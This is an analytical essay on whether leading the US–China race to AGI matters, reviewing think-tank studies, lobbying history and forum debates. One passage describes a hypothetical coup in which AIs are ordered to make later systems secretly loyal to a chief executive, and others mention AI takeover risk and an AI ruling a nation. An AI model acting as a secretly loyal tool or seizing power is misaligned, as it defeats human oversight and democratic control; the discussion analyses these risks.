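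Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* concludes that the AI race, like earlier races, is mostly a "convenient fiction" for raising money. It cites Germany's surrender before the United States had used the bomb, the ruinously expensive stalemate of the nuclear race with the Soviet Union, and the decades after the moon landings when both countries gave up sending people deeper into space.

Past races are a poor guide in one important respect. AI already helps to build its successors, whereas an atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one, so a lead in AI might grow even though the nuclear lead shrank. But an AI model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied, and a stolen copy works as well for the thief as for its maker if the thief has enough chips.

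### The sceptics' evidence

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, disputes each step of the argument that coming first is decisive. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the United States was tightening its export controls. Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as American ones, and the most used model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025.

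Graylin notes that approving a model for secret American military work can take over a year, and that the United States reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. That delay is longer than any recent estimate of China's lag. Graylin expects the leader's advantage to disappear within weeks or months unless the leader is willing to use an untested system in an all-out first strike. Graylin thinks even a successful strike would bring devastating retaliation.

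Two or three months is well below the seven or eight months that Epoch AI and CAISI measured. A bigger problem is that the evidence comes from years when people did most AI research, while Aschenbrenner's claim is about what happens when they no longer do. The point about military delays is stronger, though a government that believed it had a decisive advantage would presumably bypass bureaucratic procedures.

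Graylin also compares the competition to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. In this analogy, the United States is chasing the stag (superintelligence) alone while China collects hares (practical uses of today's AI). Graylin's choice of game assumes that neither country can build superintelligence alone, but one might well be able to, and that is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

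Aschenbrenner and Graylin's disagreement about d would produce very different estimates even if they agreed about the CCP. In the earlier invented example, leadership is worth 0.50 when d is 0.9, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's view, and 0.03 when d is 0.05, which is closer to Graylin's.

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), questions what the countries are competing for and describes two theories of what AI is worth. American investors are betting that frontier models will soon bring enormous gains in productivity, while China is betting on cheaper, narrower systems spread through its factories and consumer apps. If the Chinese theory is right, the country with the most capable model may not gain the most. Ding's work on the slow spread of technology also supports this conclusion.

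It is also unclear whether China is ahead in adoption. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese. China had about two million factory robots in 2024, more than five times the American number, while the United States is well ahead in cloud computing. CSIS does not estimate how long any of these advantages would last.

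### Jensen Huang's remark

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, doubts that it matters which country reaches advanced AI first. "In the final analysis, I don't think it does," he said in an interview that CNN (2025) broadcast on 13 July. The interviewer, Fareed Zakaria, had compared AI to electricity, which the Soviet Union used although Americans developed it, and asked whether a company should care if its AI model is American or Chinese. Huang said it made no difference in the end.

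Huang added that Americans should still want to be the best at computing. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that American leadership in AI requires developers everywhere, including in China, to build on American technology. He had also said that the Chinese military would not rely on American chips because its access to them could be limited at any time. But his answer about who gets there first did not mention superintelligence or military power. Huang was claiming that d is low for a technology that spreads like electricity. Aschenbrenner could accept that claim and still deny that AI is such a technology.

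Nvidia badly wanted to sell chips to China. Ma (2025) reported in October that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang's later statements are hard to reconcile as forecasts:

- In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Hours later Nvidia issued a softer statement in which he put China "nanoseconds behind", according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*. He also called it "vital that America wins", TechRadar reported.
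- In July 2026 he saw "zero possibility" of China running American companies off the road, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

Huang's statements are easier to reconcile as arguments for fewer restrictions. His most defensible answer may be one that TechSpot reported from another interview. Asked whether winning could be critical to national security, he said nobody really knows how AI will affect geopolitics.

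In *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, a reply to Huang in the Washington Examiner, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns insists that there is "no second place". Most of the article is about the CCP's surveillance, coercion and treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. These are reasons to give a Chinese-led future a low V, but they are not evidence that a country that came second would stay second.

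### What RAND and CNAS expect

RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military, has published several studies of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) turned the dispute over d into an economic model. In it, a leading and a following economy differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI has more uses, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But the follower copies the leader, and it takes time to turn money into working factories and data centres.

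A much simpler version shows the logic. Suppose the gap feeds on itself at a rate r each year and the follower closes it at a rate c. Then

gap after t years = gap today × e^((r − c) × t)

If r is 0.5 and c is 0.3, both invented values, the gap grows more than sevenfold in ten years. Swapping the two rates shrinks it to less than a seventh of its starting size. Whether an early lead ends in dominance or near-equality therefore depends on fairly small changes in the rates.

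Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. The follower caught up in some, while in others even a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was enough to cause dominance but was not necessary, because wider use and reinvested profits could cause it without one. The follower was much more likely to prevent dominance if it acted while the gap was small, and an intelligence explosion was generally hard to stop once it had begun.

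On this account, an intermediate value of d is an average across possible outcomes, not a measure of partial control. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and sets d at 0.9 in one and 0 in the other, gets an average of 0.45. With the gap of 0.56 in expected value from the earlier example, leadership is worth 0.25 on average, but about 0.50 in the first outcome and nothing in the second.

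In a shorter post, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma adds that efficient models such as DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in use or infrastructure. This is a good answer to Graylin, whose figure of two or three months refers only to the gap between models.

The model generously assumes that AGI substitutes perfectly for human workers and that nobody loses control of it (m = 0). Economic dominance also falls short of control over a nuclear-armed rival. The United States does not control North Korea, for example, even though North Korea's economy is tiny.

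The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, is more doubtful that coming first is decisive. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a government would still have to turn it into growth, weapons or influence at an acceptable cost, and would sometimes fail. AGI's arrival might also not be a distinct event that a rival could observe. CNAS nevertheless advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if coming second is both harmful and reversible.

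Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks it is easy to overstate both those advantages and the benefits of getting AGI first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the AI race as a marathon to spread AI through the economy rather than a sprint to AGI. The outcome could also depend heavily on how many developers can build AGI. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) includes a scenario called "The New '90s", in which centralised development leaves the United States ahead, and another called "Cold War 2", in which decentralised development strengthens China.

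Beliefs about whether coming first is decisive can be dangerous even if they are wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after AGI had appeared. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. According to CNAS (2025), the prospect of a permanent advantage has led to calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" and for military preemption to stop anyone from building such a system.

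Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang centre *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on deterrence. They argue that if one country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres, and that fear of this should deter the attempt. If they are right, the threat of war would usually prevent a lead from becoming lasting control.

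Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make coming second survivable. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Most analysts try to estimate how much coming first matters, but Frelinger and Mueller treat it as something a government can reduce, which would greatly benefit the United States if China led.

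### Who promoted the race

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing to 2017, when China's government announced its aim to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon began using those fears to their advantage. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they lobbied for more Pentagon spending on AI, and both won large contracts. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's firm warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

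The idea of an AI race with China has been used to support opposite policies. Officials under President Biden, some of whom feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance, cut China off from advanced chips. Under President Trump, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and if it isn't, there is much less reason to cut off China's supply.

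Transformer also presents evidence that China is not racing for AGI. The Chinese government's most detailed AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. This evidence is much more relevant to how likely China is to lead than to what would happen if it did. Aschenbrenner had already allowed for China not racing yet, since he expected the CCP to make a serious effort only after the importance of AGI became obvious.

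The lobbying history cannot show how large d is. People who profit from a claim may still be right, and Aschenbrenner may have started his fund because he believed his own essays. The other side has interests too. Nvidia gains if US officials think leadership matters little, and Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded RAND and another think tank that shaped the Biden administration's approach.

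A financial motive is a good reason to distrust claims that rest on the speaker's word. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017 while seeking billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But anyone can examine Aschenbrenner's claim that a two-year lead would be enough to disarm a nuclear power, regardless of his fund's investments.

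## An essay on a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, and the replies

Security analysts mostly disagree about whether a lead would last. OscarD (2025), in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, supposes that China gets a lasting lead and asks what the future would then be worth. OscarD is Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance. He posted the essay on 22 October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. He is not American, but he has far more friends from the United States than from China, and he wanted to check that his support for an American lead was not just selfish.

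He concedes that most of the familiar complaints about the CCP matter little in the very long run, and that people living under its permanent rule might be fairly well off. He still prefers an American lead, mainly because he expects a CCP-run future to miss most of what was possible.

### Persecution, censorship and planning

OscarD takes a roughly utilitarian view, which judges a future by the total welfare of everyone in it. If humanity spreads into space, there could be trillions of people or digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), and the Uyghurs and Tibetans whom the CCP persecutes today would be a tiny fraction of them. He expects nearly everyone in a CCP-run future to be culturally Han Chinese, because the party would have assimilated minorities, perhaps brutally, or left them out when it settled space.

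The arithmetic is right, but the CCP's persecution of minorities is also one of the better clues to how it would treat everybody if nobody could resist it, because everyone would then be as exposed as a minority is now. Scott Alexander answers this argument in his blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He thinks Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a superintelligence. How much we can infer from the camps about the future therefore depends on why the CCP built them.

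OscarD makes a similar argument about censorship. A regime needs to rule harshly only if it is scared of losing power. If everyone knew that revolt was impossible, perhaps because tiny drones would incapacitate anyone who turned violent, the CCP could safely let people speak freely.

Another objection is that planned economies stagnate. OscarD replies that a superintelligence might process information centrally about as well as a market does, and would probably avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial drive that ended in famine. Growth figures for existing dictatorships partly support him. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu find that dictatorships with strong institutions grow about as fast as democracies, while those built around one person grow more slowly, because of some mix of low private investment, poor public services and conflict. OscarD expects one or a few leaders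 to hold nearly all the power in a CCP-run future, which sounds like the slower-growing kind. But an economy run by superintelligence may not need private investors, so at least one cause of slow growth could disappear.

He concludes that average welfare could be fairly high. Evidence from present-day China is at least compatible with this. One commenter cited the World Happiness Report, where China scores 5.92 and ranks 68th of 147 countries, compared with 6.67 for Taiwan and 6.04 for South Korea. Another cited a 2023 Ipsos survey that ranked China first, but backed down after learning that Ipsos polls only online and so misses much of the poorer half of the population.

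### How a pretty good future could lose nearly everything

On a utilitarian view, the value of a future is roughly the number of beings in it multiplied by how well each one lives. Either factor can fall far short of what was possible without anyone suffering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CCP-run civilisation settles half the space it could reach. It supports only a tenth as many minds there as it could, because the party sees no point in creating digital ones, and each mind has a life a fifth as good as the best possible. Then

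V = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

Everyone in this future might be happier than anyone alive today. If the best realistic future contains a trillion times as much welfare as the present world, this one contains ten billion times as much, but 99% of the possible value is still missing. High average welfare therefore does not reassure OscarD, who thinks the difference between a "pretty good" future and an excellent one could be astronomical.

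But an American-led future could fall short in the same ways. If it did twice as well on each of the three factors, its V would be 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is eight times the Chinese figure but only 0.07 higher. To show that leadership matters greatly on this scale, OscarD would have to argue that the American future would come near the best one. He argues only that it would have a better chance of doing so.

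He also says that the comparison looks considerably worse for China if democracy, diversity and human rights have value in themselves. One reason is that the persecution of a small minority becomes a tiny part of the whole as the population grows, but the loss is enormous if trillions of people have no say in how they live. Suppose someone gives half the weight to welfare and half to self-government, and expects both futures to score 0.5 on welfare. If the CCP's future scores 0 on self-government and the American one 0.8, V is 0.25 for China and 0.65 for the United States, a gap of 0.40 even though welfare is the same in both.

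### Would a secure dictatorship relax?

OscarD is not sure of his own argument about censorship. He notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely loosened their control even when firmly entrenched, and that free speech may be worth little if it can't change anything. He tentatively expects somewhat more personal freedom than China has today.

Research on dictatorships is not encouraging. In *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues measured how far authoritarian leaders had concentrated power in their own hands and found that repression increases as they do. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2023) built a game-theoretic model in which technology can help both a regime and its opponents, and the regime can use repression to prevent opposition from forming. They conclude that new technology may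 strengthen authoritarian control by making many kinds of abuse easier.

Neither study covers a ruler whom nobody could overthrow. A dictator who has sidelined his colleagues still has to worry about a coup, and preventive repression makes sense only when there is a threat. So OscarD could accept both findings and still say that superintelligence changes the situation. But superintelligence would also make repression very easy. If watching everyone takes almost no money or effort, a ruler who is 99.9% safe may do it to remove the last 0.1% of risk. The CCP's leaders would also have to trust each other and each other's AI.

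A more serious problem is that the CCP restricts many things that don't threaten it. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (USG stands for the US government), a LessWrong forum discussion that began in April 2025, Jackson Wagner mentions Xi's campaigns against video games and boy bands and his view that hardship builds character. The one-child policy controlled one of the most private decisions people make, and its purpose was to limit the population, not to prevent a revolt. If the party restricts people partly because of its views on how they should live, making it secure would not remove that motive.

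Alexander is optimistic only if the ruler is not "actively a sadist", and he admits in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that this clause is "doing a lot of work". He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet this condition, and that choosing between them is not worth any reduction in humanity's chance of survival. But a ruler who is not a sadist might still insist that everyone live by one party's idea of a good life, which could lose most of the value OscarD cares about. OscarD disagrees with Alexander for much the same reason, arguing that some rulers are more likely than others to allow moral reflection.

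### Moral progress in the West and after it

OscarD thinks the best futures probably depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet. Over recent centuries, people gave more moral consideration to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he believes most of these changes began in the West. He expects a society with many competing views to have a better chance of making the next moral discovery, and doubts that Xi Jinping Thought, the party's official doctrine, is the end point of moral progress. He also thinks that even if there are no moral truths to discover, most people would probably prefer the results of a more pluralistic process.

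The evidence for this is thin. When a reader asked OscarD for a source for his claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he called the claim "vibes-based". He hears about cutting-edge science from China far more often than cutting-edge philosophy, though he realises that most of what he hears is filtered through the West. He also cites a ranking of 24 countries in which China came last for charitable giving, at 0.03% of GDP, compared with 1.44% in the United States. He rightly gives the ranking little weight, because many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do elsewhere, as one commenter explained. The same commenter pointed to Mohism, an ancient Chinese school of thought that judged actions by their consequences and emphasised human equality long before European utilitarianism. OscarD himself gives the counterexample that women's employment was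 higher in the Soviet Union than in the West from early on.

His comparison with Taiwan is better, because Taiwan shares much of mainland China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal and pluralistic. This suggests that the problem is the CCP's system of government, not Chinese values. A participant in the LessWrong discussion cites similar evidence from Christian Welzel, who used survey data from 87 countries to study support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. Japan scored higher than the United States and Britain, and the difference between Asia and the West became insignificant after Welzel allowed for education and access to knowledge.

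These findings strengthen the case against the CCP but weaken the argument from history. If moral progress comes from education and open institutions, the West's record is a guide to the future only while those institutions last, and China could adopt similar ones. The commenter titotal objected that OscarD treats the CCP's present values as fixed, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed greatly several times in the past century. OscarD replied that a superintelligence could be used to lock in its owner's values. That may be true, but the party has already moved from Mao's communes to private enterprise and could change again before any lock-in.

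Another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, thought the essay had passed over the most important factors. If a few people end up with all the power, what matters is how they decide what to do with it, and especially whether they would use new technology to become wiser. This seems right. Moral progress in the past depended heavily on people who could argue, organise and refuse to work. A ruler with a superintelligence could ignore all of them, so progress might depend on the ruler asking an AI for moral advice and taking the answer seriously. The history of Western philosophy says little about whether an American in that position would ask. (Peter McCluskey's case that the difference between the countries is small relies on the personalities of such leaders.)

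### The risk that American pluralism fails

Kevin Xia, another commenter, asked whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy after developing AGI. OscarD agreed that AI could worsen democratic backsliding there, but thought a risk of backsliding was better than starting with an autocracy.

Participants in the LessWrong discussion argued about how democracy might end. One expected whichever group controlled a superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of its own country, so that courts and elections could no longer restrain it. Another thought a secret plan to do this would need too many researchers who were willing to commit an obvious crime and trusted each other not to talk. The first replied that the researchers could be AIs, ordered to make later systems secretly loyal to the chief executive. This is a good reply because the plan would no longer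 depend on people whose consciences might lead them to prevent the coup.

OscarD's answer to Xia still holds if an American autocracy would be no worse than a Chinese one. Suppose a free American future is worth 0.3, a CCP-run future is worth 0.05, and p is the chance that American pluralism survives. If X is the value of an American autocracy, a Chinese lead is better only if

p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × X < 0.05

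If p is 0.5, X would have to be below −0.2, a future clearly worse than nothing. If p is 0.1, X would only have to be below about 0.02. On these numbers, someone who prefers a Chinese lead because of American backsliding has to believe either that American democracy is nearly certain to fail or that its failure could be horrific.

### A slight preference for the CCP, and a survey about hell

Two days after OscarD posted the essay, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about the risks of AI, commented that he was "pretty torn and may actually slightly prefer a CCP-dominated AI future", despite his family's history with the party. He considers both futures extremely risky and fears a horrific outcome.

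He agrees that the moral views OscarD likes best are more common in the West, but says the same is true of the views OscarD would like least, such as the belief that some behaviour, or even some thoughts, deserve eternal punishment. He also worries that Western subcultures could break away and found AI-run territories or space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. In that case, the pluralism that OscarD values as a source of moral progress would also protect a colony that wanted to build a hell for digital minds.

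Another commenter also thought that an American-led future had a wider range of possible outcomes, and so perhaps a greater chance of the very worst ones. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thought the range was wider for a Chinese-led future, but neither of them offered much evidence.

There is some evidence on attitudes to eternal punishment, from a survey in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, whose authors include David Althaus and Clare Harris. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who passed their checks for attention, honesty and consistency. They counted a respondent as endorsing eternal punishment only if the person gave all three of these answers:

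- agreed with a statement such as that we should create hell if it didn't exist;
- chose "Forever", the last of 11 options, for how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain;
- said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever.

Althaus replied to Wei Dai in February 2026 that about 16–19% of Chinese respondents had consistently endorsed eternal punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans, even though most people in China are atheist or agnostic. He wrote that this concern counts against a Chinese-led future if the results hold up.

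Wei Dai doubted the data because, in one table, a quarter of Chinese respondents said that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain, which he thought too crazy to be real. Althaus explained that the table covered 2,980 people, including those who had failed the survey's checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of Chinese respondents gave a figure of at least 10%. Wei Dai answered that such a large drop suggested the Chinese participants had been less careful than the British and American ones, so even those who passed might give noisier answers. Harris replied that people who answered at random would rarely meet the definition, and that removing all the attention checks had barely changed the overall result.

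Harris is right about random answers. Someone clicking at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing on the seven-point scale and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", and will almost always pick at least 1%. That gives them about a 4% chance of meeting the definition, so random answers would lower the Chinese figure. But careless people don't always click at random. A person who agrees with everything and tends to choose the last option could easily meet the definition. Althaus and Harris suspect that some people skimmed the questions and simply registered disapproval of evil.

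The two countries' samples also differ. The American respondents came from Prolific, an online panel on which 39% called themselves atheist or agnostic. In another American sample, from the service that recruited the Chinese respondents, the figure was about 14%, much closer to that in representative surveys. If religious Americans are more likely to endorse eternal punishment, the survey understates the American rate. Religion does not explain the results well, however. On the question about creating hell, Pakistan fell in the same 11–14% range as the United States and Britain, while China was in a group with Saudi Arabia and Turkey at 19–25%. (Pakistan's data were the least reliable, since only 13% of respondents there met the criteria.)

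The survey gives Wei Dai a reason to drop the claim that such views are mainly Western, but it doesn't answer his worry about breakaway colonies. The Chinese public would have little say in a future that the CCP controls, so its views on hell might hardly matter, whereas a 10% minority in a pluralistic future could have its own territory. Choosing between these futures would require knowing what the people in power want, which an online survey of the public can't reveal.

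### Alignment, war and the author's confidence

OscarD thinks a Chinese lead would also raise m, the risk of losing control. He expects a leading Chinese project to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover, because most people who deeply understand the risks of misaligned superintelligence are in the West. And because the United States is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. An American project that was a year ahead could more easily pause for three months to work on safety. He acknowledges that China might have merged its developers under state control, ending the race among them, but considers this a weak effect.

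The point about narrow leads is more about the size of the lead than the country that holds it, since a narrow American lead would be dangerous for the same reason. The point about expertise is about China, and a commenter named Joseph Chu challenged it. He cited an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, described meeting a member of China's Politburo who took the danger of an AI takeover very seriously. Hinton felt that China was more likely to act than the United States. OscarD had not seen the interview and still thought that AI safety is more prominent in the West. Both could be right, because a government can worry about a danger and still have few people who know how to prevent it.

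A participant in the LessWrong discussion complained that people ask whether American AI would be safer but not how much safer. The participant's example was a 15% chance of doom for the United States and 22% for China. If V is 0.8 for both countries and A is 0, the expected values are 0.68 and 0.62, a gap of about 0.06. An all-out effort to make the United States win would cancel this advantage if rushing raised the American risk by seven percentage points.

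OscarD argues that the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage raises the risk of war above its usual level, because neither country can credibly promise not to exploit such an advantage. But he cannot tell how the size of an American lead would affect that risk.

When a reader asked OscarD how confident he was, he said he was fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his values but quite uncertain how much better, and that each of his arguments was fuzzy. He claims no particular expertise on China. His arguments justify about that much confidence, since nearly all of them address which future is better rather than how much better.

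How much better the American future would be matters for policy, though. OscarD thinks his conclusion supports the existing effort to deny China computing power for AI. One commenter replied that the Chinese government could be worse for welfare than most liberal democracies, but that raising international tensions to stop it from winning could do even more harm. OscarD partly agreed, saying that making China more liberal might be desirable but not worth the geopolitical harm. The same could be true of export controls, and knowing only that the American future is better isn't enough to tell whether it is.

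### The view from neither country

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., who is neither American nor Chinese, set aside his own doubts about alignment and asked why people assumed that an AGI aligned with the American government would be better than one aligned with the Chinese government. He also asked what life under each system would be like for a non-citizen. Participants disagreed about whose values are more universal. One thought Americans at least argue about how to provide public goods to the rest of the world, whereas people in China had seemed confused that any country would have a policy other than putting itself first. Another worried that a country that regards its values as universal truths is more likely to impose them on everyone.

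Under OscarD's essay, Jackson Wagner linked a related Effective Altruism Forum discussion about how confident people were that it would be better for America to develop AGI first. The person who started it wanted an argument that would convince an open-minded Chinese citizen, such as a software engineer who grew up in a village without electricity. One person replied that much of China's growth came from the government ceasing to be so terrible. Others objected that this understates an extraordinary record, although South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast.

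An Indonesian participant recalled that the United States had supported General Suharto's rise to power in the 1960s, during which at least 500,000 people were killed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies and 60% to totalitarian regimes. If these figures count such killings only against the regimes that carried them out, they overstate how much safer democracies are for foreigners.

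Jamie Harris, a colleague of Althaus, was about 65% confident that an American AGI would be preferable, one of the few numbers given in either discussion. Like OscarD's answer, this does not include an estimate of how much better the American future would be.

### Sharing the wealth

One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued for China on economic grounds. The participant said that the very rich have captured most of the gains from rising productivity in the United States, and expected them to capture the gains from AGI too, leaving everyone else to survive on a basic income at best. The CCP, in this view, keeps its capitalists under control and so might build a "fully automated luxury communism". The participant considered fair distribution at least 100 times as important as American free speech. With that weighting, freedom makes up less than 1% of the score, so a slightly fairer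 distribution in China would outweigh all American freedoms.

Wagner replied that Xi's record is mixed. Xi has campaigned against inequality and corruption, but he opposes what he calls "welfarism", and in recessions he prefers investing in strategic industries to helping consumers. Wagner thought that American voters, who could change their country's direction every few years, might well demand a generous basic income if AGI took their jobs. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, is more pessimistic about the United States. Its author, who had once accepted that American companies must win, expects the country to share future wealth about as unequally as it shares wealth now, and notes that the Chinese government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI.

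Those rulings apply while workers still matter to the economy. OscarD is concerned about what happens afterwards, when a state no longer needs its people's labour and they have no political power to make demands. Research on surveillance gives this concern some support. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu argues that dictators give benefits to everybody partly because they don't know who their opponents are. Xu's theory predicts that as digital surveillance makes opponents easier to identify, dictators will use more targeted repression and spend less on benefits for everyone. Xu did find the increase in targeted repression, according to *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, an article on digital dictatorship.

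A ruler with almost unlimited wealth might share some of it, since a tiny fraction would make everyone alive rich. One of OscarD's commenters was hopeful because people in experiments give money to strangers despite having nothing to gain, but didn't know what the results would be with extremely large sums. For people alive today, whether the ruler shares could matter more than anything else in this debate. It matters much less on OscarD's scale, where most of the value depends on what happens in the rest of the reachable universe.

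### The choice governments actually face

In a reply to Tomás B., Erich Grunewald gave two reasons to prefer that AGI come from the United States. Censorship in China would make it harder for the world to learn about accidents and reckless decisions, and American courts, voters and journalists might stop someone from using an early AGI to seize power. But he pointed out in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* that people very rarely choose between American and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is between China reaching AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States and China reaching it 3 to 6 months after.

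A few extra months of American lead may be worth far less than the whole difference between the two futures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lead is worth 0.50 more than a Chinese one, and that the extra months reduce the chance of China overtaking by five percentage points. The months are then worth 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, before subtracting whatever was given up to gain them.

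## Peter McCluskey's case that the difference is small

In *Beating China to ASI*, posted in December 2025, McCluskey considers eight ways superintelligence might change who holds power, and thinks that in most of them it would matter little which country developed it first. McCluskey doubts two assumptions usually made by people who think an American lead matters: that American democracy would survive the arrival of superintelligence, and that the CCP would stay much as it is.

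McCluskey writes for people who see the race as democracy against authoritarianism, and assumes that AI is fully aligned with at least one human and that its effects are about as important as those of the industrial revolution, or a bit more so. The first assumption sets m, the risk of losing control, to zero. McCluskey leaves that risk out because people who base their policy on it already agree that the race matters little, though the risk had not been enough to make McCluskey neutral about China winning.

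The second assumption supports an argument from history. Before the industrial revolution, democracy was uncommon, few people could vote, and there was little nationalism and hardly any state welfare. What followed would have surprised experts of the time, so McCluskey thinks we should not extrapolate much from today's governments. That is a good reason to be unsure of any estimate of V, but it doesn't show that leading is unimportant. Britain industrialised first and came to rule about a quarter of the world's people. Its lead did not last, which suggests a low d, but its colonies lived with the consequences for generations.

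### The eight scenarios

| Scenario | What happens | McCluskey's preference |
|---|---|---|
| One leader in control | A superintelligence loyal to one person conquers the world | None clear; the leader's personality matters far more |
| Benign AI ruler | One AI rules for the good of a nation, humanity or all sentient creatures | None clear |
| Several equal AIs | Several projects reach about the same level | None; being first brings no lasting advantage |
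| Control through share ownership | An AI company becomes something like a world government, run by its shareholders | United States, but not strongly enough to justify a race |
| Manipulated elections | Attack ads or covert foreign messages decide elections | China, weakly |
| Democracy fades | Elites no longer fear strikes or revolts, so they stop sharing power | United States, slightly, for its culture |
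| AI-improved government | Voters, or in China party members, rely on excellent policy advice from AI | Little or none |
| Governments little changed | AIs stay neutral in politics, and powerful people are content with the governments they have | United States, clearly |

McCluskey gives no probabilities but says the last scenario seems the least likely. That is enough for a rough calculation. If the eight scenarios covered everything without overlapping, the least likely of them could have a chance of at most one in eight. Suppose all eight are equally likely, a clear preference is worth 0.50 and a slight one 0.05 (both invented, and both already allowing for the chance that a lead doesn't last). Then

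effect = (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.07

This effect is about a seventh of the 0.50 in the first invented example, consistent with McCluskey's "only a minor preference" for an American winner. Nearly all of it comes from the last scenario. If that scenario had a 4% chance and the others shared the rest equally, the effect would fall to about 0.03.

The result also depends on the scenarios in which McCluskey sees little difference, and some of those judgements are doubtful. In the scenario where AI improves government, the United States becomes something like a futarchy, in which voters choose the goals and forecasts determine the policies. China does the same, but only CCP members vote. McCluskey expects a "Marxist utopia" there because he thinks most members sincerely believe in a workers' paradise. But the party has only about 100 million members, so roughly 93% of the population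 would have no vote, which is a large difference for anyone who values self-government in itself.

The weak preference for China is also shaky. McCluskey thinks China's professional elite is much less vulnerable than American voters to attack ads and manipulative tweets. He may be right, but anyone trying to manipulate the Chinese government has far fewer people to fool and could target each of them individually.

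McCluskey takes the share-ownership scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Bostrom proposes that companies developing AGI sell shares worldwide, even to rival governments, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. He estimates that world stock ownership has a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90 to 0.92. Ownership of a nationalised American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. So the choice of ownership structure could matter a lot even if the United States were certain to win.

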